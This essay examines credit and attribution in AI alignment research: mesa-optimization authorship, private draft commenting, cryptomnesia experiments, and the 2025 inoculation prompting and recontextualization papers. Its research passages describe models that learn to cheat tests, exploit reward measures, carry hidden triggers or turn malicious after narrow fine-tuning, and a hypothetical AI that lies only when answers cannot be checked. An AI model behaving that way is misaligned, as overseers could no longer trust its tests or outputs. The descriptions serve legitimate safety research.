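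Academic writers usually shorten a list of five authors to the first name and "et al." Hubinger's name comes first because the four equal contributors are listed alphabetically. If all five names were in alphabetical order, the paper would be "Garrabrant et al.", after the one author outside that group. The first name therefore doesn't show who contributed most, but a reader who sees "Hubinger et al." or "Hubinger and colleagues" without having seen the paper's first page will probably assume that Hubinger led the work and the others helped.

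LessWrong's *Mesa-Optimization*, the wiki entry that replaced the one on daemons, cites "Hubinger et al." as the primary reference for the concept. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of mesa-optimizers* lists five authors for the paper, of whom only Hubinger is correct, and attributes it to the Future of Humanity Institute instead of MIRI. There is no way to know whether the short citation contributed to the wrong names, but someone who knew the paper only as "Hubinger et al." would have had no reason to notice them.

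Hubinger is also the most visible author for reasons other than alphabetical order. The forum sequence and the repository are both under his username, evhub, and he discussed the paper on the podcast AXRP (2021). Explaining a paper in public is a real contribution, but it isn't evidence of who thought of the ideas. Hubinger doesn't claim more than his share in the interview. The host, Daniel Filan, reads out all five names at the start, and Hubinger says "we" when he describes the paper's aims. He also credits a diagram about robustness to a post by "Vlad", presumably Mikulik, and a scenario of cascading failures to Christiano.

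A writer who wants to divide the credit more fairly can name all five authors at the first mention and refer to the paper by its title after that.

### How much credit consolidation deserves

The authors cited Yudkowsky's article at the point where they replaced its term, which is evidence against a charge a sceptic could make, that they renamed his idea and got famous for the new name. Neither Yudkowsky nor Christiano appears to have said anything like this, but their silence is weaker evidence. It is only a modest sign that they were content, particularly in Yudkowsky's case, because he has said that he usually avoids tracing concepts back to himself.

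"Risks from Learned Optimization" also made the idea much easier to criticise. Dai had complained in 2009 that readers could not use the description of timeless decision theory to look for mistakes. Readers of the Arbital article on daemons had largely the same problem, because it never specifies what makes something an optimizer. The 2019 paper does specify this, and it acknowledges uncertainty about whether internal search is necessary or sufficient for the coherent goals it worries about.

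Filan, who had written the 2018 post on bottle caps that the paper cites, questioned this definition in the interview. He said that training selects mainly for behaviour and that people know little about what goes on inside neural networks, so it might be easier to define optimizers by how they behave. Hubinger replied that behaviour in training can't show whether a model has the right goal or one that merely coincides with it. He thought the definition had to be about internal structure, because which of these models training produces depends on the kinds of internal structure it favours.

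Filan also thanked him for the glossary, which is unusual in a machine learning paper and defines 23 terms in the revised version. Hubinger told AXRP that one of the paper's aims was to create terminology. He expected people to use some of the terms differently later, but the glossary would at least tell them what the authors had meant. Readers had no such glossary for "corrigibility" when its meaning began to vary.

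LessWrong editors adapted the old wiki entry partly by replacing terms. They changed a sentence warning that an AI "may produce daemons that break alignment" to refer to mesa-optimizers, and otherwise left it as it was. The edit treats the two terms as interchangeable, though they are only close in meaning. Yudkowsky's article was largely about an intelligent AI that accidentally creates daemons while optimizing parts of itself, and two of his four safeguards depend on what that AI understands or chooses to build. The 2019 paper mostly sets that case aside. The current LessWrong entry still gives the older names and mentions Dai, Yudkowsky and Taylor, so readers can find where to look for the older question.

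## Comments in shared Google Docs

"Risks from Learned Optimization" lists people who gave feedback without describing what most of them contributed. Much of the feedback on alignment writing is given as comments in private Google Docs, so readers of the finished text may not know that a commenter fixed an argument. Wei Dai asked about this practice in a LessWrong question dated 12 January 2019, *Why is so much discussion happening in private Google Docs*.

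Dai's impression was that the Google Docs drafts he had seen drew ten times as many comments as a typical Alignment Forum post. Nobody had counted, so the true ratio could be quite different. Some comments only corrected typos, but many were substantial. Dai preferred to comment in public, where his points would not be lost if the author left them out, and had trouble understanding why others preferred to comment privately.

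### Why people comment in private

Several people answered that mistakes matter less in a private draft. Lukas Gloor said that a comment polished for the public takes three to five times as long to write as a rough one, which often removes the motivation to comment at all. Gloor gave the example of a remark that AIs might carry out some complex sequence of actions. Friends would read this as one possibility among many, but strangers might think the writer was oddly confident about the future, so in public Gloor would feel a strong urge to add tedious qualifications.

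The user ESRogs mentioned people who speak for an organisation and don't want an offhand thought on the record. Raemon, a member of the LessWrong team, agreed that secrecy matters for some documents but thought a general sense of safety mattered for more of them. In public, a critic may attack a loose remark and miss its point. Whoever made the remark must then either spend time on something incidental or appear to ignore the criticism.

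Another user, Elo, said that people take a comment in a Google Doc as an attempt to help and a comment on LessWrong as an attack. Habryka, who works on the site, replied that conversations are usually only about as collaborative as the trust between every pair of participants allows. A public discussion is much more likely to include two people who distrust each other, since five people make ten pairs and a hundred make 4,950.

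Comments in a Google Doc appear next to the text they discuss, which Raemon thought helped people keep track of a complicated discussion. Authors can revise the text as comments arrive, so the second draft comes about "sort of invisibly". Raemon meant this as praise, but revising this way also makes it easy to lose track of whose comment led to a revision.

### The case for private drafts, and who gets to see them

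The user Thrasymachus gave the fullest defence of sharing drafts privately, arguing that authors usually know who their best critics are, so asking everyone would lower the average quality of the criticism. Authors who send someone a draft also implicitly promise to take that person's criticism seriously, which they don't owe to every commenter on a public post. Thrasymachus thought the field benefits too, because small groups refine early work while little is at stake, and authors then publish something they are willing to back with their reputation. Any remaining disagreement is worth having in public, because both sides have had time to develop their positions.

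On this view, unused comments are a minor problem, because a commenter can rewrite them for the public and stop helping authors who keep ignoring their comments. Someone replied that in practice people don't repost their comments, and that reminding them to won't change their incentives. This seems right, since rewriting a comment for strangers takes the extra time that Gloor described and also requires explaining a draft they have never seen.

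Thrasymachus was more worried about people who would benefit from one of these networks but can't get in, and proposed that insiders invite outsiders who commented well in public.

Dai replied that this made him anxious, because if he wrote a poor comment he might not be invited again, and would then miss arguments that authors might publish much later or never. He also felt he had to make a good first impression on participants he had never talked to because they didn't write on public forums.

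Although people had been discussing Dai's decision theory for years, he still learned of drafts that mattered to him by luck. Someone with no public work would presumably be even less likely to hear about such drafts. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, had felt the same anxiety about commenting, though not often or strongly. Raemon expected to feel it among unfamiliar people or people of higher standing, and said that commenting among people one already knows feels dramatically different.

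Evan R. Murphy later suggested that Google could let commenters hide their comments or their names from everyone except the draft's authors. This would probably make people less nervous, but only the commenter and the authors would know who had made a good point.

### How a comment loses its author

In an invented example, Gil drafts a post proposing that researchers test an AI's honesty by asking it questions whose answers they already know. He shares the draft with nine people.

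1. In March, one of them, Farah, comments that the AI might learn to recognise the questions researchers can check, and lie only in answer to the others.
2. Gil agrees. He rewrites a paragraph to include the objection and makes a more modest claim for his test.
3. He marks Farah's comment as resolved, and it disappears from the page.
4. In June he publishes the post and thanks all nine people, in alphabetical order, for helpful comments.
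5. The following year, Hana writes a paper about honesty tests and credits the objection to Gil, because she read it in his post.

Farah's name appears beside her objection in the comment. When Gil rewrites the paragraph, he puts the objection in the text without her name, and resolving the comment hides the connection between the two. The list of thanks includes her name but doesn't link it to the objection, and it may mainly show readers whom Gil knows. Hana has no reason to suspect that anyone but Gil thought of the objection, and if she did suspect it, she would have nine people to ask.

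Gil could have kept the name by beginning the new sentence with "Farah pointed out that". Hana would then probably have credited Farah and cited Gil's post as the place where the objection appears. Adding the name is easiest while the comment is still open and Gil can see who wrote it. If he waits until June, he has to search the resolved comments or rely on memory.

The search may be harder if the draft drew many comments, because Google limits how many a document can hold. Google's *Use comments, action items, & emoji reactions* advises people who reach the limit to continue in a copy without the resolved comments, which stay in the original. If Gil finished his post in a copy, Farah's objection would be in a file he no longer used. If Farah had mentioned Gil with the @ sign, Google would have emailed him her comment, but she would still need to save a copy for herself.

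Farah could also post her objection under the published post. But the post already contains it, so she would seem to be repeating Gil unless she explained that she had raised it in the draft, and many people would find that awkward to do to a friend. It would be much easier for Gil to credit her.

Gil should ask Farah before crediting her, however. If she works for an AI company, she may have commented privately because she didn't want her employer's name associated with a passing thought. He also doesn't need to credit everyone who corrected his punctuation. A reasonable criterion is whether the post would claim something different without the comment. Farah's objection meets it, because Gil would otherwise have claimed too much for his test. Whether she should also be a co-author is a separate question, and research institutions have formal rules about it.

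If Gil had rejected the objection, it would probably have stayed in the document, as Dai feared. Hana might then have thought of it independently and published it first. Only Farah and the people with access to Gil's draft could have known that Farah had the idea before Hana.

### Drafts that later writers cannot cite

An author who shares a draft can lose credit too. Suppose Gil never publishes, and a year later Imran, another of his nine readers, writes about honesty tests. Imran knows that part of his argument comes from Gil, but a citation would send readers to a document they can't open.

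Imran could cite Gil's draft as a personal communication, which would at least tell readers whose idea it was. But he should ask Gil before revealing that the draft exists, and Gil may say no. Gil may have lost confidence in the argument, or he may think the subject is dangerous to publicise. If Gil only objects to being named, Imran can write that part of the argument comes from someone else's unpublished draft. Readers will then know that Imran isn't claiming that part as his own, though Gil will get no public credit.

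If Gil wants no mention at all, Imran has to choose between dropping the subject and publishing without giving credit. Dropping it respects Gil's wishes, but it also lets Gil reserve a subject indefinitely by circulating a draft. If Imran instead publishes without credit in September, say, and Gil publishes in January, readers will assume that Imran had the idea first. It would be fairer for Imran to tell Gil what he plans to publish and when, so that Gil can publish first or agree to some wording.

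Imran might also have had the idea before he opened the draft. He would have trouble convincing Gil, who knows only that Imran read the draft and later wrote something similar. Someone who never had access to the draft could claim independent discovery much more easily. People already working on a subject can protect themselves by saying so, and perhaps sending their own notes, before they read a colleague's draft on it.

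### Forgetting where an idea came from

Imran may sincerely believe that he thought of Gil's idea himself. Psychologists call this cryptomnesia, or unconscious plagiarism. Under Alan Brown and Dana Murphy's definition, quoted in Loterre, an online collection of scientific vocabularies, an item seems original to a person even though they or someone else produced it earlier.

Brown and Murphy published the standard experiment on unconscious plagiarism in 1989. Group members took turns giving examples of a category, then later tried to recall their own examples and to produce new ones. Plagiarism Today's *Is Cryptomnesia Real?* (2018) reports that participants mistook other people's ideas for their own in 3 to 9 per cent of cases. The rate depends on the task. In *Eliciting cryptomnesia* (1993), people who took turns with a computer to find words in puzzles plagiarised unconsciously substantially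 more often than Brown and Murphy's participants had.

The design of the 1989 experiment may have inflated its figures. Hollins, Lange and colleagues (2016) point out in *Giving and stealing ideas in memory* that participants had to recall as many items as they had originally produced. Someone who had produced four and remembered three might fill the last space with an answer they knew was somebody else's.

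Perfect and Stark (2012), in *Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall*, let people leave spaces blank and told them not to guess. Their experiments are also closer to what happens in a shared draft, because students had to improve one another's ideas. In groups of four, students took turns suggesting unusual uses for a brick, a shoe, a paperclip and a button, until each had given four ideas for each object. They then wrote three improvements to some of the ideas, imagined others, and did nothing more with the rest. A week later they tried to list their own original ideas. Twenty-seven students completed this experiment, and another twenty-nine completed the recall task in a second version, with ideas for improving their university, their city centre and student life.

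The table gives the average number of other people's ideas that each student listed as their own:

| What the student did with the idea after the first round | Uses for objects | University and city life |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.26 | 0.62 |
| Imagined it | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Improved it for their own use | 1.37 | 1.59 |
| Improved it for an older person's use | 1.35 | 1.59 |

In a full group, each row covers twelve ideas from other people, so in the first experiment students claimed about 2 per cent of the ideas they had left alone and about 11 per cent of those they had improved. In the second experiment they claimed about 5 and 13 per cent. Improving an idea for someone else had the same effect as improving it for oneself, so personal relevance doesn't seem to be the cause. Perfect and Stark favour the explanation that improving an idea feels much like thinking of one, and that people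 later confuse the two memories.

They also summarise their earlier experiments, in which improving ideas twice led people to claim up to thirteen times as many of them as of ideas left alone. The effect grew with a longer delay and persisted when the researchers offered money for avoiding it.

Gil did something similar when he worked Farah's objection into his own paragraph. A year later, he may honestly remember the objection as his. Farah could make the same mistake about Gil's honesty test if she had suggested several improvements to it. Yudkowsky's false memory of coining "corrigibility" is also consistent with this pattern, though a single case can't show what caused the mistake.

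Imran's situation is closer to that of students in the last part of the experiments, who had to think of sixteen new ideas and avoid everything from the first session. On average, they repeated nearly three old ideas in the first experiment and nearly two in the second. Some of these may have been their own. Improving an idea didn't make them more likely to repeat it, so someone who has only read a draft could also reproduce part of it and think it was new.

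People also mistakenly credit their own ideas to others. Most experiments could not detect this, because they asked participants to recall only their own ideas. Hollins and colleagues had people work in pairs, then asked some to recall their own ideas and others to recall their partner's. Those recalling their partner's ideas often included their own, and they made this mistake more often than the other group made the reverse one. In an earlier study that Hollins and colleagues describe, the pattern was the same for ideas nobody had improved, but reversed for ideas that participants had improved. So people don't always misremember in their own favour, but they seem more likely to do so after working on an idea.

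People also tend to overestimate their own share of joint work. Hollins and colleagues cite 1979 studies by Ross and Sicoly in which people estimated their contributions to various joint efforts, including how much a student and a supervisor had each put into a thesis. The two shares often added up to more than 100 per cent, as they would if each person claimed 60 per cent.

These experiments tested students on small ideas, mostly over short periods. A researcher may work on an argument for months, which should increase confusion about its source, but may also have documents to check. None of the experiments measured how often researchers make such mistakes. Perfect and Stark say only that, in their experience, private disputes and resentments about the source of an idea are rather more common than public ones. The results also can't settle a particular dispute, because someone who took an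 idea deliberately and someone who forgot where it came from would both say it was theirs.

### What LessWrong offers now

In 2019, Dai thought that private comments on LessWrong's shared drafts could perhaps become public later, and asked whether anyone used the feature. Raemon said Google Docs mainly lacked a button for publishing all the comments along with the finished text. LessWrong's team was considering ways to make its drafts work more like Google Docs, but could not promise anything soon.

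LessWrong now has most of the features that people praised in Google Docs. *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, online by March 2026, describes an editor that saves automatically and lets people with access to a draft comment on passages or suggest edits. The announcement doesn't mention any way to publish those comments with the commenters' names. Post authors who want to do so would apparently have to copy the comments by hand into the post or its public comments, ideally after asking the commenters.

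Comments on LessWrong drafts can also be lost. LessWrong's guide to its editor warns that if an author has shared a draft only by link and then turns off link access, comments and suggestions made with the older editing software disappear. They may come back if the author turns shared editing on again, but only for an unknown length of time. An author who did this just before publishing could unintentionally erase the record of who had helped.

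Comments on published posts don't have this problem, because they carry their authors' names from the start. *Suggestion*, a LessWrong post, asked for inline comments on published posts, arguing that inline commenting was one reason so much work stayed in private Google Docs. LessWrong has since introduced side-comments, which appear next to a passage if they quote it exactly. This removes one reason for commenting in private, but side-comments are still public, so they don't help people who fear being wrong in front of strangers.

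The new editor does attach names to passages in one case. If an AI model wrote or substantially edited part of a post, the author must put that part in a block headed with the model's name. One reader suggested a similar block for human writing, perhaps with the writers' names. This would be useful when an author pastes in a colleague's paragraph. If it followed the same rules, though, it wouldn't have helped Farah, because authors don't have to label arguments they developed with a model's help if they write the text themselves, and Gil had put Farah's objection into his own words.

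### Discussing unfinished work in public

Some writers favor having more of these conversations in public. Reducing Suffering's *Why I Prefer Public Conversations* argues for this mainly because other people can find a public discussion later. More than half of those who answered a question about how they found Felicifia, an online forum, had found it through Google. Someone who finds an objection this way normally also finds the name of the person who made it.

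Rob Bensinger of MIRI made a related argument on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do as much good as they can. He supported sharing drafts in general, but thought it was often better for people to make mistakes in public and let others correct them in the comments. He argued that a polished post hides the disagreements that produced it, which makes the author's reasoning harder for readers to judge. He hoped that if established people did this, others would follow.

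A critic answered that people take Bensinger's group seriously whatever it publishes, so its members risk little by being wrong in public. Giving them more room for rough work might even discourage less prominent people who disagree with them. The critic thought Bensinger would do more good by finding flawed but promising work by lesser-known people and saying what was valuable in it. This would also better address the problem Dai described, because outsiders would get useful comments without first having to learn that a private document existed.

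The Effective Altruism Forum has also tried to make unfinished work less risky to publish. Its *Draft Amnesty (2026)* lets people post drafts with a notice that the text may be unpolished or not fully checked. They can invite every kind of criticism or ask mainly for comments that develop the idea. If Gil had posted his draft this way in March, Farah could have made her objection publicly under her own name, and Imran would have had something to cite.

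## Inoculation prompting: two teams with one idea in 2025

Inoculation prompting is a way of training an AI model on flawed examples without teaching it the flaw. During training, each flawed example comes with an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour. After training, users leave the instruction out, and the model is less likely to misbehave. In 2025 two teams working separately on this technique learned of each other before publishing, and agreed to release their papers together and use one name for the technique. The agreement prevented a quarrel between them over priority, but it is still unclear who had the idea first.

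### How the technique works

Engineers often fine-tune a model by training it further on example prompts and good responses. Suppose the responses are programs that cheat by returning the answer a test expects without solving the problem. A model trained on them will learn to cheat. To inoculate it, the engineers keep the responses but change each prompt to ask for code that passes only the given test. The model can now produce these responses by following instructions, so the training does less to make it cheat in general.

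In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) demonstrated the effect with languages. They took short mathematics questions and wrote half the answers in Spanish and half in French. After they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on the mixture, it answered unrelated questions in Spanish about 60 per cent of the time and in French about 40 per cent. They then repeated the training with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" attached to the Spanish examples only. The new model never answered in Spanish when tested without the instruction. When they attached a similar instruction to the French examples instead, the model never answered in French.

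Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the unwanted trait less surprising, which reduces the pressure on the model to change. The standard training penalty for a response is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives it. If the model is choosing only between Spanish and English, each Spanish example raises its score for Spanish by an amount proportional to 1 − p. Suppose p is 0.001 without the instruction and 0.95 with it. The instruction then reduces 1 − p from 0.999 to 0.05, so the increase is about a twentieth as large.

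This explanation is probably incomplete. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, report that training with a fixed but arbitrary prompt can also stop a trait from appearing once the prompt is removed. The model may simply tie what it learned, including things its trainers wanted it to learn, to the presence of that prompt. Riché and Warncke, who also co-authored the paper by Tan, tested setups from both teams. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes inoculated models that still misbehaved when given a harmless system prompt, the background instruction a model receives before a conversation.

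### Two papers and one announcement

The other paper has the same main title. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, concentrate on whether a model can still learn useful skills while the technique suppresses the bad behaviour. The two projects overlap much more in method than in their experiments:

| | Tan and colleagues | Wichers and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation | Anthropic Fellows Program |
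| Models | Mainly GPT-4.1, with some repeats on open models | Small open models |
| Unwanted behaviour | General malice learned from narrow bad examples, hidden triggers, traits passed on through unrelated data | Cheating on tests, false correlations, flattery, abusive replies |
| Description of the other paper | Concurrent work on small models in additional settings | Concurrent work that doesn't measure the effect on learning new capabilities |

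Wichers and colleagues submitted their paper on 6 October 2025, according to the preprint server's record. Two days later, a joint announcement, *Inoculation prompting* (2025), described both papers as released that day. The announcement appears on the Alignment Forum profiles of both Wichers and Tan.

The main evidence about the agreement is a footnote in the joint announcement. According to the footnote, the groups learned of each other's work too late for merging to make sense, but in time to coordinate the name and the release. It credits the name to "Daniel's group" and includes thanks to everyone involved for caring more about impact than about "personal accreditation". It gives no date for the discovery, which could have come a week or two months before release, and no account of how it happened.

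Wichers and colleagues credit the name more precisely. Their acknowledgements state that Tan suggested it when they discovered that both teams were testing the same idea. They repeated on Anthropic's research blog on 16 October that the other team had proposed the name. MIRI's 2014 paper on corrigibility left out this kind of credit, and seven years later people had to find a Facebook comment to restore it.

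Both teams also write that they "introduce" the technique. Each paper cites the other as concurrent, so a careful reader of either will learn about both. But "concurrent" only means that the projects ran at the same time. It is not evidence of independent discovery, because two teams can work concurrently on an idea that both heard from the same person.

Some evidence suggests that the teams started from different problems. In the comments on the joint announcement, someone who had worked on the Wichers project recalled its original theory that a model would stay corrigible if its instructions asked for whatever training rewarded, because it would never learn to go against them. Tan and his colleague Niels Warncke had co-written the paper on emergent misalignment, which showed that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code could make it malicious in general. They may have come to inoculation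 while looking for a way to prevent this. Different starting points make it more plausible that each team thought of the technique independently, though a remark from a colleague could have helped either of them.

### What was already public

The emergent misalignment paper, published in February 2025, contained a close precedent. Training on insecure code did not make the model malicious if the prompts asked for insecure code for educational purposes. The paper reported this effect in one case but did not present it as a general way to train models. Tan and colleagues studied the educational version again and concluded that the educational request works as a kind of inoculation. They were open about the connection, and two of them had helped produce the earlier result.

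In July 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues first posted a paper on "persona vectors" that came closer to a general method. In what they called preventative steering, they pushed a model's internal activity towards an unwanted trait during training and stopped afterwards. The joint announcement describes this as a version of inoculation prompting that uses steering. Tan and colleagues add that Chen's team had also tried "preventative prompting" and found that it could in principle deal with failures such as hallucination, when a model makes things up.

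The second finding matters more for priority because it apparently involved prompts too. If it was in the July version, a form of the technique was public under another name more than two months before the October papers. The October teams would still deserve credit for the technique's current name and for testing it much more widely. Two co-authors of Chen's paper also had ties to the October teams. Henry Sleight advised Wichers's team, and Tan's team thanked Owain Evans for feedback and discussions.

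Older work contains parts of the idea. In 2023 Tomasz Korbak and colleagues trained language models on text labelled as good or bad, so that the models could learn from bad text without producing it when asked for good text. Wichers and colleagues cite this work but note that such methods need a label for each example, while theirs needs only a description of the bad behaviour.

A commenter on the joint announcement pointed to another possible precedent, a similar experiment that Vivek Hebbar had suggested in a post called "When does training a model change its goals?" The commenter was interested in what the results implied about whether a model's goals survive training, and did not complain about credit. The commenter didn't say whether either team had read the post, or how similar the experiments were.

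### Recontextualization

A third group, Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues (2025), described a closely related idea in *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*. They worked under Alex Turner and Alex Cloud in MATS, a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors. In their post, dated 14 October, six days after the joint announcement, they say they developed the method at the same time as inoculation prompting was being developed.

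Recontextualization changes the prompt between two stages of training. To make a model more honest, the trainers first ask it for an honest answer. They then change the prompt to ask for a lie and train the model on the new prompt with the original answer. If that answer is honest, the model learns to be honest even when someone asks it to lie, and if it is a lie, the model learns only that it may lie on request.

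The three groups describe the relationship between re-contextualization and inoculation prompting differently. Tan and colleagues treat "re-contextualization" as another name for inoculation prompts. Wichers and colleagues describe it as inoculation prompting applied to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts. Azarbal and colleagues call their method a more general form of context distillation, an older technique in which a model writes answers with extra instructions and then trains on those answers without the instructions.

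The experiments support keeping the names separate. In one test by Azarbal and colleagues, the model wrote 50 answers to each task and trained on those that scored best on a measure it could exploit. Using the same prompt for both steps made the model exploit the measure more, even if the prompt encouraged exploitation, while recontextualization made the model exploit it less. In a test with a lie detector, asking for lies at both steps also did worse than recontextualization. One of the researchers agreed in the comments that this was the equivalent of inoculation prompting, and suggested that it failed because asking for lies also produces more of them. Inoculation with a fixed set of examples doesn't have this problem, because the instruction can't change the examples.

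Even so, the two projects overlap. Wichers and colleagues propose, as future work, having the model answer an ordinary prompt and then training it on that answer with a prompt that requests bad behaviour. Azarbal and colleagues tested this as one form of recontextualization. Azarbal and Gillioz are co-authors of the Wichers paper, and Wichers is a co-author of theirs, so it would be hard to say which project the plan belonged to.

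### Shared mentors and programmes

The same people appear in different roles across the three projects:

| Person | Tan and colleagues | Wichers and colleagues | Azarbal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Tan | First author | Thanked for the name | Cited |
| Samuel Marks, of Anthropic | Thanked for feedback and discussions | Last author and adviser | Thanked for sharing ideas |
| Nevan Wichers and Aram Ebtekar | Cited | First two authors | Thanked for sharing ideas, and co-authors of the paper |
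| Ariana Azarbal and Victor Gillioz | Cited | Co-authors who advised on ideas and experiments | First two authors |

MATS also connects them. Five of the Wichers paper's authors list MATS as their affiliation, the recontextualization work was done there, and MATS lists Tan as its fellow on the paper by Tan and colleagues.

In a network like this, two teams can easily end up with the same project. A mentor who advises several fellows hears many unpublished ideas and may repeat one without remembering who suggested it. Fellows also talk to each other, and a question raised in one group's chat can become another group's experiment. Often teams can reach the same idea independently, because everyone has read the same recent paper and is looking for the obvious next step. Shared contacts can also reveal an overlap before publication. Marks gave feedback to one team and advised the other, so the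 teams may have found each other through him, but neither paper gives the date of his conversations with Tan's team.

Fellowships make it particularly hard to tell who had an idea, because a mentor may offer a fellow a project, the fellow may arrive with one, or they may work it out together. Wichers and colleagues include a contribution statement, which many papers lack. It credits Wichers with the idea for selecting good inoculation prompts and the main experiments, and Ebtekar with the theory. Three MATS scholars, Christine Ye, Emil Ryd and Neil Rathi, "developed a proof of concept". Azarbal and Gillioz advised on ideas, and Marks and three others advised on the project as a whole.

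A reader can't tell from the statement who first proposed asking for the unwanted behaviour, though one more clause would have settled this. The proof of concept suggests that somebody tried the technique before Wichers, the first author, ran the main experiments, so the idea may not have started with him. The three scholars could have thought of it themselves or been testing a mentor's suggestion.

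Omitting who supplied the idea can hurt either a mentor or a fellow. If a mentor supplied it, citing the paper as "Wichers et al." credits a fellow, who would probably not want more than a fair share. If a fellow supplied it, readers may assume it came from the well-known researcher at the end of the author list. A project can record who supplied the idea, whatever the formal rules on authorship are.

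Author lists can also change after an idea becomes public. Both October papers cite the recontextualization work with eight authors, not including Ebtekar. The post by Azarbal and colleagues now has a citation for a December 2025 preprint with nine authors, including Ebtekar, who may well have joined the work in between. Nothing public explains the change, and nobody has objected to it.

### What a coordinated release settles

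The two teams gave up any claim to priority by date when they published together. This was probably good for both. Without an agreement, whichever team heard of the other first would have had a reason to rush, and the slower team might have had months of work dismissed as a repeat. Wichers's team had senior advisers at a large AI company, so the agreement may also have reassured the smaller organisation. A common name, which decision theory has never had, also helps readers, since anyone who searches for it should find both papers.

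Keeping the papers separate was useful because their results did not fully agree. In the comments on the joint announcement, someone from Tan's team argued that an instruction works poorly if it describes only half the training examples, as the team had found with hidden triggers. A member of the other team, evidently Wichers, replied that the same instruction had worked well on an even mix of correct and cheating programs, and proposed follow-up experiments. If the teams had merged early and chosen one set of experiments, they might have missed the disagreement.

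The public comments also left a better record of help than a private draft would have. Readers asked whether inoculation would damage a model's ability to follow instructions if the training examples were already good. Wichers ran more tests and revised the paper to report no damage for the coding examples and some for the Reddit replies. The paper's acknowledgements mention only Tan, but anyone can still find the readers' questions beneath the announcement. In the same discussion, the commenter from Tan's team credited one point to Geoffrey Irving and one concern to Jordan Taylor. Tan and colleagues thank both in their paper, but only in a list of names.

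The agreement covers only the two teams that made it. If someone else had described the technique to a member of either team over lunch in the spring of 2025, that person would now find two papers that introduce it and cite each other, which could make its origin look fully explained. Objecting to two teams would also be harder than objecting to one, particularly just after people had praised them for their generosity. As far as the comments show, no one has publicly made such a claim, but people who share ideas in conversation often have no record of having done so.

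Teams that coordinate a release could reduce this problem by publishing a short history with their papers. The history would give the month each team started, who proposed the project, the earliest dated document and when the teams found each other. The teams could also ask readers to report earlier versions of the idea. Here the announcement already had a section on related work and a footnote on how the teams cooperated, so the history would have added perhaps four sentences.

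## How alignment writing acknowledges private help

Wichers and colleagues thanked Tan for suggesting the name "inoculation prompting", but they did not say who had first proposed the technique. Such gaps are common even when authors are generous with their thanks. Alignment writers acknowledge private help in several forms, and readers can learn quite different things from them:

| Form | Example | What readers can learn | What stays unclear |
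|---|---|---|---|
| Blanket thanks | The Alignment Journal's announcement thanks three researchers for support and feedback | Who helped before the announcement | Whether anyone's feedback changed the plan |
| Itemised credit | A footnote in the 2025 forum announcement of inoculation prompting credits the name to "Daniel's group" | Which team supplied the name | Who first proposed the technique |
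| Personal communication | Dai reports on LessWrong that a researcher privately admitted having little idea how their work would lead to safe AI | At least one researcher has this doubt | Who it is, and how many others share it |
| Contribution statement | The 2025 paper by Wichers and colleagues, from Anthropic's fellowship programme, divides the work among its authors | Who ran the main experiments and who worked on the theory | Who had the idea |

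Blanket thanks are most useful when the list is short. Someone tracing an idea in the journal's plan has three people to ask besides the organisers, while the learned optimization paper thanks fourteen. Authors can make a list more informative by showing who helped most. In a LessWrong post of 20 June 2019 that argued for more research on strategies for reducing risks to humanity's survival, the authors thanked two people for useful input and were especially grateful to a third for thorough feedback. This tells readers whom to ask first, though not what the feedback was about.

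Readers can easily infer too much from itemised credit. Someone skimming the 2025 footnote could credit Tan's group with the whole technique, much as Holtman's first wording about corrigibility could lead people to credit Miles with the concept. The fuller acknowledgement in the paper by Wichers and colleagues makes this mistake less likely.

The main weakness of an unnamed personal communication is that other people cannot weigh it against their own evidence, as Dai's report shows. He also knew of someone who had left an AI safety organisation partly because they had come to think that safe, competitive AI was too difficult to achieve. Dai had good reason not to name anyone. Another participant in the discussion had a very different impression of the field, but set the disagreement aside because they thought the two of them could not resolve it without discussing specific people.

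A single sentence in the 2019 strategy post credits one of its three authors with writing the text, another with many of the ideas and the third with much of the editing. The contribution statement by Wichers and colleagues is much longer but tells readers less about where the ideas came from. Experimental papers may tend to leave this out because it is usually obvious who ran an experiment, while an idea may have grown out of several conversations. Even so, a statement that the authors no longer remember who proposed the project would tell readers more than leaving the question out.

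### *Superintelligence* and the conversations behind it

Attribution is much harder for a book that draws on years of discussion, such as *Superintelligence*, which Bostrom published in 2014 while directing the Future of Humanity Institute. Later writers often cite it for terms like "treacherous turn", but it is less clear how many of its arguments began with Bostrom.

The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, a profile of Bostrom, describes the book as "not intended as a treatise of deep originality". On this account, Bostrom applied the rigour of analytic philosophy to a messy collection of ideas from the margins of academic thought. He would then deserve credit mainly for making the ideas precise and widely known, which is a large contribution, but not for having them first.

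In his review essay *Superintelligence*, which shares its main title with Bostrom's book, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2015) found Bostrom's arguments remarkably similar to those in Yudkowsky's earlier posts and essays. This is good evidence of overlap but weak evidence of who influenced whom, because the two men had moved in the same small circle for years. As with the paperclip maximizer, the order of publication may not be the order in which they had the ideas.

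Some of the arguments in this circle may never have been published. In a LessWrong discussion, a contributor who had written several posts on AI strategy asked whether insiders had already thought of everything in them and, if so, why nobody had written it down, since doing so had not been very hard. Someone from MIRI replied that Yudkowsky, Shulman and Bostrom had probably considered most of the ideas, though they would have to confirm it. The same person added that strategy meetings at MIRI quickly turned to arguments that people like Yudkowsky and Shulman had known for more than five years.

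If that is right, the contributor may have been the first to publicly state arguments that others had known privately for years. An author who later used one of those arguments in a book could cite the contributor's post, which readers could check, but this might suggest that the contributor had the idea first. Citing a conversation with Shulman might credit the idea more accurately, but readers would have to take the author's word for it. The best footnote would mention both, which an author can do for a few arguments but probably not for every one in a long book.

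The right person to credit can also change while the author is still writing. In a hypothetical example, an author presents an unfinished argument at a seminar in January. A listener improves it and describes the result to a friend in March. The friend, who has never met the author, posts the improved version in June. The author reads the post and adds the improvement to the manuscript in September. Citing the friend's post would accurately show where the author found the improvement, but it would leave out the listener, and readers couldn't tell that most of the argument came from the author.

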